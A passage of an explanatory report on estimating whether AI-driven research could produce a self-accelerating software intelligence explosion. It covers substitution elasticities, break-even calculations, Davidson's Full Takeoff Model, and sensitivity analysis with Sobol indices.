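Surveys also combine two effects that *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates. In its model, a 1 per cent rise in the level of technology increases the research input from each unit of computing power by η (eta) per cent and reduces by μ (mu) per cent the share of research tasks that only people can do. Once those human-only tasks limit progress, more AI labour per chip helps little, but shrinking their share removes the limit. A fourfold gain could come from either effect, with different implications for the next few years. By design, the model excludes shortages of computing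 power for training and experiments.

AI companies' figures on automation are even less direct measures of e. Anthropic says that the lines of code its engineers merged per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, but a line of code isn't a fixed amount of research. It also compared Claude's decisions about how to proceed with a research project with those of human researchers. Mythos Preview's decisions were better 64 per cent of the time, up from 50 per cent for Claude models released in 2025. In system cards, AI generally beats people who have 8 to 40 hours for an optimisation problem, but rarely solves complex debugging problems. These results show which tasks AI can take over, but to estimate e, a modeller would also need to know how much those tasks were holding research back.

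### Substituting researchers for computing power

The effect of σ shows up only when one input grows much faster than the other. The table below, calculated for this report, gives the factor by which research effort rises if a company adds researchers (human or AI) but no chips, assuming the two inputs matter equally at the start.

| σ | Twice the researchers | Ten times | Unlimited researchers |
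|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 0.83 | 1.40 | 2.8 | 32 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 3.2 | no limit |
| 2 | 1.46 | 4.3 | no limit |

In an example from *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, which corresponds to a σ of 0.83, an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers would speed up software progress only about 30-fold. The maximum speed-up rises to about 500-fold at a σ of 0.9 and 500,000-fold at 0.95. A σ just below 1 therefore prevents software progress from accelerating forever, but would hardly limit the acceleration in the first few years.

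For a long time, modellers had to borrow estimates of σ from other industries. Epoch AI, as quoted by Forethought, knew of no good estimate for AI research and pointed to Oberfield and Raval (2014), who studied capital and labour in manufacturing. Manufacturing may be a poor guide to AI research.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate σ directly. In their model, if σ is above 1, software progress can explode when λ is greater than β. If σ is below 1, it can explode only when β is negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as technology advances. Human researchers could then have set off an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible. But the model holds the computing power for experiments fixed, and Eth and Davidson point out that better algorithms have historically also reduced the compute that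 each experiment needs. If each chip can run more experiments as software improves, the number of experiments grows along with research labor, which raises the limit on software progress.

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from how companies responded as computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. Their 27 observations, one per company per year, cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. The slope of a line through the data gives σ if a 1 per cent rise in wages relative to the price of computing power leads a company to use σ per cent more computing power per employee.

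The baseline estimate of σ, the elasticity of substitution between computing power and labor, was 2.58. At that value, if wages rise tenfold relative to the price of computing power, a company uses about 380 times as much computing power per employee, so the two are easy to substitute for each other.

Another version of the estimate allows for the possibility that larger models may need larger experiments. Its input is the number of experiments a company can run at close to the scale of its biggest model, calculated as the company's research computing power divided by its training computing power. Training runs have grown so fast that the price of one such experiment has risen faster than wages. Companies did not respond by replacing experiments with people, and the estimate of σ was −0.10. The theory does not allow a negative σ, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero,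 which would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

Whitfill and Wu repeated both estimates with different data and methods:

| Data or method | σ, computing power as the input | σ, near-frontier experiments as the input |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards only | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
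| Different calculation of computing prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local wages used to isolate price changes | 2.77 | 0.13 |

The 0.89 estimate differs qualitatively from the main one, although they describe the alternative results as qualitatively similar. It is below 1, which makes computing power and labour complements even in the baseline version. Its standard error is about 0.1, so values slightly above 1 also fit. Changing how they priced computing power was enough to move the estimate across the threshold of 1.

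The second column has a more basic problem, which is that the number of near-frontier experiments is fixed by assumption. Whitfill and Wu had one report of how OpenAI divided its computing power in 2024, with research getting a third as much as training, and they applied that ratio to every company in every year. They warn that the estimate could be badly wrong as a result. The assumption also puts training computing power on both sides of the regression. This leaves only changes in headcount for relative prices to explain, and those are very weak evidence about whether people can replace experiments.

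Whitfill and Wu also give a reason to doubt the baseline. If it were correct, adding training computing power to the regression should not have changed σ, but it changed σ completely. Still, they consider the baseline's data better, and don't settle on either version.

Estimating σ from prices works only if companies choose the cheapest mix of inputs, can adjust it freely, and face price changes unrelated to changes in how research is done. AI companies have been growing too fast for free adjustment to be a safe assumption. If researchers also became better at using chips, their wages and their use of computing power would both rise, and the regression would wrongly count this as substitution. Whitfill and Wu tried to avoid this problem by using only the part of the price change they could trace to local wages for skilled workers. Their 27 observations still provide far fewer than 27 independent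 tests, because wages, chips and model sizes all followed strong trends over the decade.

### The response of capability to efficiency

The best-measured factor is c. Cunningham and colleagues compare ECI scores with the computing power used to train each model, and find that the score rises by about 6.5 points each time the natural logarithm of computing power rises by 1. Doubling computing power adds about 4.5 points, and a tenfold increase adds about 15. They treat c as constant because the relationship has stayed close to a straight line over many orders of magnitude.

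That is an estimate of how capability responds to computing power. The paper applies it to efficiency by assuming that an algorithm that halves the computing power needed raises capability as much as doubling the number of chips. This assumption fails if algorithms help more at large scales than at small ones, and the paper cites some evidence that they do. In that case, a company that found better algorithms but bought no more chips might gain less than 6.5 points.

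A regression across models can also overestimate c. Models trained with more computing power tend to be newer and to have better algorithms, so unless the regression separates the two effects, its estimate of c includes some of the gains from algorithms. Public estimates of training computing power have become scarce since 2024, and AI companies have published little about how capability responds to the reinforcement learning that now follows basic training. Measuring efficiency at several scales would resolve most of these problems.

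### The response of output to capability

A modeller who includes economic loops needs to know how much output rises when AI improves, but there is very little direct evidence. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by Ivan Yotzov and colleagues of more than 5,000 executives. Nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent and output by 0.8 per cent over the next three.

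The answer changes if output means an AI company's revenue, which can pay for chips just as economic growth can. AI companies' revenue has been growing about threefold a year. If, for illustration, capability rises by 10 ECI points a year and causes all the growth in both cases, each point adds 0.03 per cent to output under the executives' forecast and 12 per cent to the companies' revenue. These figures differ by a factor of more than 400, so a modeller has to decide whose output to use in the feedback loop before looking for data.

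Neither figure isolates the effect of capability. Firms take time to adopt AI, so today's output may reflect models from a year or two ago. Revenue also rises when a company finds more customers for the same model, and it leaves out benefits that users don't pay for. In 2026, Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues asked people how much money they would accept to give up AI chatbots, and estimated that the value to consumers substantially exceeds the companies' revenue. The benefits users don't pay for provide no money for chips. Investors supply much of that money because they expect future revenue, so the loop could strengthen before output or revenue changes.

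For the wider economy, Cunningham and colleagues would like records that link the tasks each firm uses AI for to that firm's output, and that track both as models improve. For AI companies, they would like estimates of how better models affect the cost of raising money.

### Studies that would narrow the ranges

AI companies already have much of the missing information. Cunningham and colleagues ask them above all for the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency, the division of research spending between staff, data, experiments and inference, and some direct measure of AI's contribution, such as the share of technical advances that AI produced. Knowing how spending is divided would help estimate both r and e, because r depends on the weights of the inputs and the cost-share estimate of e depends on the share spent on inference.

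A company unwilling to reveal how it divides its research spending could publish the total and an index of the prices it pays. Subtracting the growth in prices from the growth in spending gives the growth in research effort. The company would have to build the index itself, because no existing index suits a business in which computing power rapidly gets cheaper and wages don't. Outside evaluators could also see the figures in confidence, as METR did at Anthropic, but then other researchers can't check the calculation.

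Even the most detailed accounts would not determine σ. The most convincing study would randomly assign staff and experimental computing power to research teams and compare their progress. Cunningham and colleagues point out that this is expensive, and suggest varying the amount of AI labour instead of human labour. Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers random computing budgets, and testing whether algorithms that work in small training runs also work in large ones. If they do, computing power is less of a bottleneck. Only a few organisations could run this test at the largest scale.

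The cheapest method Cunningham and colleagues suggest is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. In principle, the answer for doubling both determines λ (41 per cent more progress would mean λ is 0.5), and the other two answers then determine σ and the relative weights of the inputs.

In practice, doubling the number of researchers is too small a change to distinguish between values of σ. In the first table above, it raises research effort 1.40-fold when σ is 0.83 and 1.41-fold when σ is 1, a difference no manager could judge. Having ten times as many researchers raises it 2.8-fold and 3.2-fold, respectively. Experiments should also vary the inputs by a factor of ten or more.

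To estimate e, Cunningham and colleagues want a randomised trial of the productivity gain from extra capability. Researchers could do the same kinds of task with an older or a newer model, chosen at random, on the same inference budget. Consecutive models may be too similar for this to work. Opus 4.7 and 4.8, for example, differ by one ECI point. If the productivity gain is 9 per cent per point and task times vary widely (a standard deviation of 0.8 in their logarithm), a trial would need about 1,350 tasks in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the 5 per cent significance level. With models five points apart, about 55 would be enough, but the result would be an average over all five points. The trial would measure only the gain in people's work, and the modeller would have to combine that with σ and the weight of labour to obtain e.

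## Break-even values and varying one parameter at a time

No published trial has measured e, the rise in research effort when AI becomes more capable. A modeller can still calculate how large e would have to be for AI progress to accelerate by itself, and then judge whether the real value is likely to be that large. The break-even value is the parameter value at which a model's conclusion changes. The modeller can find it with one line of algebra in a small model. In a simulation, they can start with one value on each side of it and keep halving the interval, which becomes about a thousand times narrower after ten runs.

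A forecaster can draw the conclusion without knowing the parameter's exact value if all the credible evidence lies on one side of the break-even value. If the evidence lies on both sides, she at least knows which measurement would settle the question and how precise it has to be.

### How much AI has to help

The condition for self-sustaining acceleration is r × e × c > 1. Cunningham and colleagues have usable estimates of r and c but not of e, so they solve for e. They assume that algorithmic efficiency triples every year and that research effort does too, because staff and chips have each grown roughly threefold. The return to research, r, is then ln 3 / ln 3 = 1. For c they use the slope of 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) per unit of log computing power. This gives

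e > 1 / (1 × 6.5) ≈ 0.15

To reach the tipping point, each extra ECI point therefore has to raise research effort by about 15 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so in this model Anthropic would reach the tipping point if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 made its research about 15 per cent more productive.

For comparison, the fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's staff reported works out at about 9 per cent per point over 16 points. Since 9 is less than 15, Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is probably not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration. (The formula works in natural logarithms, where the break-even value is 0.154 and the estimate is ln 4 / 16 = 0.087. The calculations below use these exact values.)

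Progress would have reached the tipping point if AI had raised research effort about 12-fold over those 16 points. Later in 2026, Anthropic employees with access to the best internal model gave METR the same estimate of the gain from AI. But they were describing a newer model, which probably scores higher than Opus 4.8, so the gain has to be spread over more points. Their estimate also covered only their own work.

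### Stress-testing the verdict

The break-even value depends on the estimate of efficiency growth. The threefold estimate covers only pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Cunningham and colleagues also cite estimates of 3.5-fold and tenfold growth a year for the whole of model development. Growth of 3.5-fold lowers the break-even value only to 13 per cent. Tenfold growth raises r to ln 10 / ln 3 ≈ 2.1 and lowers the break-even value to about 7 per cent, which is below the 9 per cent estimate.

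The table combines both growth rates with the fourfold gain and a twofold gain. The twofold gain is the top of the range in METR's survey of technical workers. Each cell gives r × e × c.

| Uplift over 16 ECI points | Efficiency grows threefold a year (break-even 15%) | Efficiency grows tenfold a year (break-even 7%) |
|---|---|---|
| Twofold (4% per point) | 0.28: no acceleration | 0.59: no acceleration |
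| Fourfold (9% per point) | 0.56: no acceleration | 1.18: acceleration |

So the conclusion holds in three of the four cells. It fails only in the fourth, which combines both high figures, and there are reasons to doubt that combination. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. Even if staff do get four times as much done, at least 85 per cent of that gain (in logarithms) would have to carry over into research effort to keep the product above 1. If labour has a weight of only one-third, the result is 3 per cent per point, which is too low in either column.

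Research effort may also be growing faster than threefold a year, as OpenAI's surge in AI coding suggests. In the bottom-right cell, growth of 3.7-fold a year would be enough to bring the product back below 1, although a ratio calculated during such a surge understates r.

The 9 per cent is an average since early 2025, so the original verdict is less reassuring if e is rising. Cunningham and colleagues note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. If the gain per point rose in a straight line from zero, and the total gain over 16 points was fourfold, the last point would add about 17 per cent. That is above the break-even value even if efficiency only triples each year. The calibration is decent evidence that AI progress was not sustaining its own acceleration on average since early 2025, but much weaker evidence about late 2026.

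The break-even value also depends on which loops the model includes. In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues add a second loop, in which better AI finds cheaper ways to run AI models, so the same chips supply more AI labour, which then improves training algorithms. The strengths of the two loops add together, so if the first contributes 0.56, the second has to contribute 0.44 for progress to accelerate. They think the second loop is weak at present, citing a test in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents quickly found some cheap improvements, but their gains levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending per run. Their results came from a single run, so the test is only weak evidence of how the loop will behave with better models.

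### The Full Takeoff Model

A single break-even value is not very informative when a large simulation has many uncertain parameters. The usual quick test is one-at-a-time analysis. The modeller runs the simulation with every parameter at its central value, then tries a low and a high value for one parameter and resets it before changing the next. A model with 30 parameters needs only 61 runs. The modeller can then rank the parameters by how far each one moved the result.

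An early example is the Full Takeoff Model, which Davidson (2023) used in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* to forecast how long it would take to go from automating 20 per cent of cognitive tasks to automating all of them. Epoch AI wrote the code and ran the simulations. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* describes the accompanying website, where readers can enter their own parameter values.

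The calculation is like working out how long a journey will take from its distance and speed. The distance is the factor by which effective compute has to grow between training an AI that can do 20 per cent of cognitive tasks and training one that can do them all. Davidson calls this the effective FLOP gap (a FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on a computer). He guessed four orders of magnitude, or 10,000-fold, but considered anything from one to eight plausible. The speed is how fast effective compute in the largest training run grows through better software, more computing power per dollar and higher spending.

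He built up the estimate in stages, which makes it unusually easy to see where the answer comes from:

| Stage | Length of takeoff |
|---|---|
| Simple division, no help from AI: 4 orders of magnitude at 0.5 a year | 8 years |
| Simulation with more realistic limits on human investment | about 12 years |
| The same simulation with AI automating research and the economy | about 5 years |
| Median when all the parameters vary together | about 3 years |

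The last line comes from a Monte Carlo analysis, which runs the model many times, drawing a random value for every parameter each time. The median takeoff was 2.9 years for tasks in the general economy, with a 10 per cent chance of less than 0.8 years and a 10 per cent chance of more than 12.5. For tasks in software and hardware research, the median was 4.3 years. The website's *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* gives a median of 3.6 years for the economy, based on a different set of runs.

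These forecasts are now mainly of historical interest. In 2023 Davidson estimated that AI could readily automate less than 1 per cent of cognitive tasks, and that software efficiency was doubling about once a year. Newer simulations, such as the AI Futures Model, start from much more capable systems. But the Full Takeoff Model is still a useful case study because Davidson published so much about what did and didn't affect its results.

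### What moved the result

The effective FLOP gap was one of the most influential parameters. The full version of the study, *Takeoff speeds report*, calls the way tasks are spread across training requirements a "hugely important and uncertain" input. AI takes over research suddenly if most tasks become automatable at about the same level of effective compute, and gradually if those levels are spread out.

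The other was the difficulty of developing AGI, which here means AI that can do practically all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional. Easier AGI makes takeoff faster in two ways. First, the gap can't be larger than the distance between today's largest training run and AGI, so a low training requirement rules out a large gap. Second, developers would still be using only a small fraction of the world's chips for their largest training run when takeoff began, so they could cross much of the gap by using a larger fraction. In Davidson's simple calculation, effective compute grows by 0.7 orders of magnitude a year while that fraction can rise, and by 0.4 afterwards.

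Some inputs that look important made little difference. The model assumed that 1.6 million people worked on AI software in 2022, which *Takeoff speeds report* says was 10 to 100 times too high. This hardly mattered because automation in the model nearly always had to wait for enough computing power to train a capable AI, and seldom for enough to run the copies needed to replace all those people. The physical limit on hardware efficiency also made little difference, provided it was at least 10²⁵ FLOP per dollar.

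A ranking like this applies only to the output the modeller has chosen. If the requirement for AGI is held fixed, a larger gap makes takeoff longer but also makes AGI arrive earlier, because AI that can do 20 per cent of tasks arrives sooner and has more time to speed up research. Whether a large gap is a "fast" or a "slow" assumption therefore depends on whether the modeller is forecasting when AGI will arrive or how abruptly.

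*Takeoff speeds report* also tests the feedback itself by running five scenarios with and without AI automation. The scenarios differ in how long AGI takes to develop and in whether the other assumptions favour a fast takeoff (aggressive) or a slow one (conservative). The figures are for tasks in the general economy, and the last column is calculated from the other two.

| Scenario | Takeoff with AI automation | Without | Speed-up |
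|---|---|---|---|
| Short timeline, best guess | 3.7 years | 16.5 years | 4.5-fold |
| Medium timeline, best guess | 5.0 years | 14.0 years | 2.8-fold |
| Long timeline, best guess | 15.7 years | 63.6 years | 4.1-fold |
| Medium timeline, aggressive | 0.4 years | 0.9 years | 2.3-fold |
| Medium timeline, conservative | 27.0 years | 46.5 years | 1.7-fold |

The report summarises the effect as a roughly 2.5-fold speed-up. That is a fair rough average, but the same change shortens takeoff by six months in one scenario and 48 years in another. Varying one parameter at a time around the medium best guess would have shown only a nine-year reduction.

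### A reviewer's objections

In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, one reviewer warns that varying a parameter while the others stay at their defaults is misleading if the model would respond differently at other settings. The reviewer asks for each parameter's effect averaged over the values of the others, the effects of pairs of parameters, and the correlation between each parameter and the result across the Monte Carlo runs. Varying all the parameters together, as Davidson did, partly answers the objection, but a spread of results doesn't by itself show which parameters caused it.

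The reviewer also criticises some of the evidence for the size of the gap, which compares weak and strong performance within a single field, such as Go. The reviewer considers this the wrong comparison because the gap depends on how much harder some kinds of work are for AI than others. Several of the remaining estimates are lower bounds, and the reviewer objects to averaging them because the largest lower bound is the one that matters. If the reviewer is right, the true gap could be well above four orders of magnitude. Davidson describes his figure as a guess only weakly informed by evidence, so the disagreement is mostly about where to centre a very wide range.

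The reviewer also objected that one trade-off was switched off in the forecasting model. Developers can often get better answers from a weaker AI model by letting it use more computing power when it runs, and the reviewer thought the results were too sensitive to this trade-off to leave it out. According to the published summary, the framework does model this possibility, which is one reason its median date for AGI is ten years earlier than in the forecast it builds on.

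The reviewer's last major objection is that the model has no delay between developing an AI system and putting it to use. The report treats delays as a smaller gap, which may get the length of takeoff roughly right but the pattern of growth wrong. For example, progress can't approach infinite speed if each improvement takes at least a month to introduce. Davidson lists missing delays as a limitation, along with sudden breakthroughs that the model can't represent. He adjusted his personal forecast by eye to allow for both. His median stayed at 3 years, but his 10th-to-90th-percentile range widened to 0.3–20 years.

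### A parameter that nearly cancels out

Varying one parameter at a time can also show that an unknown parameter isn't worth measuring. METR's *Uplift is insensitive to σ, assuming ~8× code output* is an interactive chart that estimates uplift, meaning how much more research people do when AI helps them write code. Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between coding and a researcher's other work. The chart assumes that code output has risen eightfold, about the increase that Anthropic has reported for its engineers. Overall uplift then stays within 3 per cent of a factor of 2.83 for any σ between 0.5 and 2.

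Changing σ has two effects that nearly cancel. When σ is low, more code is of little use without more of everything else, so researchers spend less time coding. If code output has still risen eightfold, AI must have made each hour of coding far more than eight times as productive. When σ is high, researchers spend more time coding, which accounts for part of the eightfold rise, so the speed-up per hour is smaller. But each bit of speed-up is more useful, because code can substitute for other work.

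The table shows this for a researcher who initially spends half her time coding, an assumption that reproduces METR's figures. The last two columns show her uplift if code output had risen by other amounts.

| σ | Speed-up per hour of coding | Time spent coding | Uplift at 8 times the code | At 2 times | At 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23-fold | 17% | 2.75 | 1.53 | 3.8 |
| 1 | 8-fold | 50% | 2.83 | 1.41 | 10 |
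| 2 | 4.8-fold | 83% | 2.91 | 1.31 | 26 |

A modeller can ignore σ when code output is eight times as large. METR explains that σ's effect cancels out there because 8 happens to be close to e² (about 7.4, where e is the mathematical constant). Being able to ignore σ helps with the calibration above, because an uplift of about 2.8 over the same 16 ECI points would leave r × e × c at roughly 0.89 even if efficiency grows tenfold a year. But when code output is 100 times as large, the uplift is almost seven times as large with a σ of 2 as with a σ of 0.5. The chart therefore supports ignoring σ when interpreting recent data on coding, but not in forecasts where code output keeps growing.

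### Where one-at-a-time analysis misleads

The most serious problem with varying one parameter at a time is that it misses interactions. In the two-by-two table above, a modeller whose central values are a twofold uplift and threefold efficiency growth starts with a product of 0.28. Raising the uplift to fourfold gives 0.56, and raising efficiency growth to tenfold gives 0.59. Neither change comes near the tipping point, so she would report that her conclusion is robust to both. But making both changes together gives 1.18, which is past the tipping point.

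An interaction between two parameters can even hide the effect of one of them completely. Under full automation, the total elasticity E is 1 + β(r − 1), where β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. If r is held at 1, its central value in the calibration by Cunningham and colleagues, changing β has no effect on E. But if r is actually 1.5, then with the starting growth rate from the earlier worked example, efficiency becomes infinite after about nine years when β is 0.2 and after little more than two years when β is 0.8.

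The opposite error is to vary one parameter alone when existing data tie it to another. Suppose past growth rates imply that r, which equals λ/β, is 1.2, and the modeller's central values are 0.6 for λ and 0.5 for β. If she lowers only λ, to 0.4, r drops to 0.8 and the modelled growth fizzles out. But those values no longer fit the past growth rates. To fit them, she also has to lower β to 0.33, which keeps r at 1.2 and lowers E only from 1.1 to 1.07. *Takeoff speeds report* makes the same point about duplicated research effort. Allowing for more duplication raises the estimated returns by exactly enough to leave the condition for a software explosion unchanged, though it can delay the response when research effort starts to grow faster.

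The ranking of parameters also depends on the ranges the modeller chose. In the simple version of the Full Takeoff Model, the length of takeoff is the gap divided by the speed, so doubling the gap has the same effect as halving the speed. Varying the gap from one to eight orders of magnitude changes the length from 2 to 16 years, while varying the speed from 0.4 to 0.7 orders of magnitude a year changes it only from 10 to 5.7 years. The gap looks more than three times as important with these ranges, but if it varied only from three to five orders of magnitude, the two parameters would look about equally important. A long bar on a sensitivity chart may therefore reflect a strong effect, a wide range or both, and readers need to see the range to tell which.

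Setting every parameter to its best guess doesn't necessarily produce the median forecast. In the Full Takeoff Model, the best guesses gave a takeoff of 5 years, while the simulation's median was 3. Part of the difference arose because large gaps are incompatible with low requirements for AGI, and excluding these impossible combinations lowered the median gap from 4 orders of magnitude to 3.3. The rest came from the possibility that AI research is easier to automate than other work, which could only make takeoff faster.

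The chosen range can also miss a threshold if the central value is too far from it. In the calibration with threefold efficiency growth, varying e between 4 and 12 per cent per ECI point changes how quickly progress slows, but it slows in every run. Readers couldn't tell from a chart of those results that 16 per cent produces a different kind of future. Listing the break-even value next to each parameter's range fixes this with little extra work.

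Another precaution that takes little extra work is to repeat the one-at-a-time analysis from a second starting point, preferably on the other side of the tipping point. If the ranking of the parameters changes, interactions matter, and the modeller has to vary the parameters together and use something like the Sobol index to measure how much of the spread each one causes.

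## Varying all parameters together

In a Monte Carlo analysis, the modeller gives each uncertain parameter a probability distribution and runs the model thousands of times, drawing new values each time. Some runs will combine, say, a fourfold uplift with tenfold efficiency growth, a combination that varying one parameter at a time would miss. The modeller then calculates how much of the spread in the results comes from each parameter.

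### Drawing the parameters

The modeller first needs to choose a single number whose variation the analysis will explain. Near a tipping point, the level of technology A at the forecast date can be unsuitable. If the total elasticity is above 1 in some draws, A may already be infinite by that date, and then it has no finite average or variance. The modeller can avoid this problem by using a yes-or-no outcome (1 if progress accelerates by itself, 0 if it doesn't) or the logarithm of A at a date before A becomes infinite in any draw.

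Each parameter then needs a distribution. A uniform distribution makes intervals of equal width equally likely, so a value between 1 and 2 is as likely as one between 2 and 3. A log-uniform distribution makes intervals equally likely when their endpoints have the same ratio, so a value between 1 and 2 is as likely as one between 2 and 4. A log-normal distribution, which is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, suits a growth rate with a published estimate and confidence interval.

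The modeller also has to decide which parameters are correlated. If she draws them independently, she assumes that knowing the value of one would not help her estimate another. That is wrong for λ and β when past growth rates fix their ratio. She can instead draw the ratio and one of the exponents and calculate the other, or discard draws that contradict the historical record.

The number of draws is the easiest choice. With 1,000 draws, a share near 50 per cent has a standard error of 1.6 percentage points, which falls to 0.1 with 200,000 draws. Extra draws make the calculation more precise but can't correct a badly chosen distribution. If each run is slow, spreading the draws more evenly saves time. *Parametric Sensitivity Analysis* (2025) lists several ways to do this, including Latin hypercube sampling, which divides each parameter's range into equally likely slices and takes one value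 from each.

### Dividing up the variance

Let Y be the result and x one of the parameters. The first-order Sobol index of x is

S = Var(Mean[Y given x]) / Var(Y)

"Mean[Y given x]" is the average result when x is fixed at one value and the other parameters vary. If that average changes a lot as x changes, the index is high. The index is the share of the variance in Y that would disappear, on average, if the modeller learned x exactly.

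The total-effect index also counts the interactions between x and other parameters:

T = Mean(Var[Y given everything except x]) / Var(Y) = 1 − S(everything except x)

The total Sobol' index T of a parameter x equals the share of the variance that would remain if the modeller learned every parameter except x. *Robustness of the Sobol' indices to distributional uncertainty* (Hart and Gremaud, 2018) explains that T is never smaller than the first-order index S when the parameters are independent, and that the difference between them measures x's interactions with the other parameters.

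In the earlier calibration, progress accelerated only if uplift was fourfold and efficiency grew tenfold a year. Suppose that each of those high values has a 50 per cent chance, independently of the other. Progress then accelerates in a quarter of the draws, and the variance of the outcome is ¼ × ¾ = 0.1875. Learning that uplift is fourfold raises the chance of acceleration to ½, while learning that it is only twofold lowers the chance to zero. The variance of those two chances is 0.0625, so uplift has a first-order index of ⅓. Efficiency growth has the same index, and the remaining third of the variance comes from the interaction between the two parameters. Each parameter therefore has a total-effect index of ⅔.

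A forecaster who can measure only one parameter should compare first-order indices. To simplify the model by fixing a parameter at its central value, she needs that parameter's total-effect index to be low, because a parameter with almost no effect of its own may still matter in combination with others. *A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice* (2025) notes that a total-effect index doesn't show which interactions contribute to it.

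Hart and Gremaud (2018), in *Robustness of the Sobol' indices to marginal distribution uncertainty*, explain how to estimate both indices. The modeller draws two separate tables of random parameter values, A and B, with one row per draw and one column per parameter. For each parameter, she makes a mixed table by copying A and replacing that parameter's column with the one from B. Then she runs the model on every row of every table. A row of A and the matching mixed row differ only in that parameter, so T is half the average squared difference between their results, divided by the variance of the model's results. A row of B and the matching mixed row share only that parameter, so S is the covariance of their results, divided by the same variance.

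With p parameters and N draws, this takes (p + 2) × N runs. Six parameters and 200,000 draws need 1.6 million runs, which is quick if the model is a formula. But a simulation with 30 parameters that takes a minute per run would need 22 days for 1,000 draws. The usual solution is an emulator, a fast statistical approximation that the modeller fits to a smaller number of real runs. *A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice* demonstrates this with an emulator based on 1,000 runs.

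### Two conditions for a software explosion

Karthik Tadepalli of GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, applied these methods to the software intelligence explosion in October 2026. His *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* treats AI research as a large set of tasks, some of which only people can do. The tasks complement each other, so a shortage of work on some of them holds back AI research as a whole.

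To accelerate progress with a fixed number of people and chips, AI must improve in two ways. It must take over more of the tasks, which Tadepalli calls capability, and do more work per unit of computing power on the tasks it already does, which he calls efficiency. Doing the same task better also counts as efficiency in this model.

Neither improvement is enough alone. If people still have to do 10 per cent of the tasks, even unlimited AI labour could raise research output only about 370-fold, using Tadepalli's central value for σ, 0.61. Halving the human share raises that ceiling almost sixfold, but the ceiling stops rising if the share stops shrinking. If instead AI can do nearly every task but never becomes more efficient, the same AI labour has to cover more tasks. Chips that can run AI labour worth nine times the human staff could then raise output at most tenfold.

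Tadepalli turns these requirements into ratios of growth rates:

efficiency returns = g_ν / g_R > 1

capability returns = k × s × g_h / ((1 − σ) × g_R) > 1

Here g_ν is the growth rate of efficiency and g_R is the growth rate of research effort, which he measures mainly by the number of staff at AI companies. The first ratio is the return to research, r, applied to the cost of running AI.

The capability ratio needs more inputs because nobody has published a full list of AI research tasks showing which ones AI can do. Tadepalli instead uses METR's time horizon, which grows at the rate g_h. He assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its horizon and none longer, and that the share of working hours in tasks longer than T is proportional to T^(−k). With k at 1.31, each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60 per cent of the work that still needs people. The ratio also includes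 a factor s, the share of horizon growth that came from better software, because extra chips can't contribute to a software explosion.

These are the inputs he used, with growth rates in natural logarithms per year (0.92 means growing 2.5-fold a year):

| Input | Central value | Range | Distribution | First-order index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of efficiency, g_ν | 0.92 | 0.42–2.02 | log-normal | 0.45 |
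| Growth of research effort, g_R | 0.86 | 0.64–1.15 | log-uniform | 0.11 |
| Growth of time horizon, g_h | 1.93 | 1.57–2.36 | log-normal | 0.00 |
| Software's share of that growth, s | 0.46 | 0.31–0.71 | uniform | 0.01 |
| Spread of task lengths, k | 1.31 | 0.52–1.87 | log-uniform | 0.02 |
| Substitution between tasks, σ | 0.61 | 0–0.83 | uniform | 0.02 |

The evidence for some of these parameters is thin. Tadepalli estimated k from only 15 tasks that took people more than four hours, the longest taking 18.5 hours. When he included every task over one hour, the estimate dropped from 1.31 to 0.52. He found no estimate of σ between AI and human work on research tasks, so he took the central value from *GATE*. The model also requires σ to be below 1. Above 1, the capability condition would hold automatically.

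### What the draws show

In 200,000 draws, the efficiency returns had a median of 1.07, with 95 per cent of the values between 0.45 and 2.52. The capability returns had a median of 2.01 and ranged from 0.60 to 8.22. Efficiency passed its test in 56 per cent of the draws and capability in 85 per cent. Both passed in 49 per cent, and only those draws produced an explosion.

With every input at its central value, the capability returns are 3.45, far above the median of the draws, because the central values of k and σ are near the upper ends of their ranges. Lowering only k to 0.52, or only σ to zero, leaves the returns at about 1.4, but lowering both reduces them to about 0.5. Varying one input at a time would therefore have made the capability condition look safe.

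Efficiency growth has by far the largest first-order index, 0.45. A forecaster who learned its exact value would still be as uncertain, on average, as someone who put the chance of an explosion at 16 or 84 per cent. Almost none of the draws in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth produced an explosion, compared with 85 per cent in the fastest fifth.

The index of 0.45 understates how much efficiency growth matters because it leaves out interactions with the other five inputs. Tadepalli also calculated that learning those five inputs together would remove 24 per cent of the variance, so the total-effect index of efficiency growth is 1 − 0.24 = 0.76. Interactions account for the difference of 0.31. If a yes-or-no outcome has a probability near 50 per cent, a total-effect index of 0.76 means that drawing a new value for efficiency growth while holding the other inputs fixed would change the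 outcome in about 38 per cent of cases.

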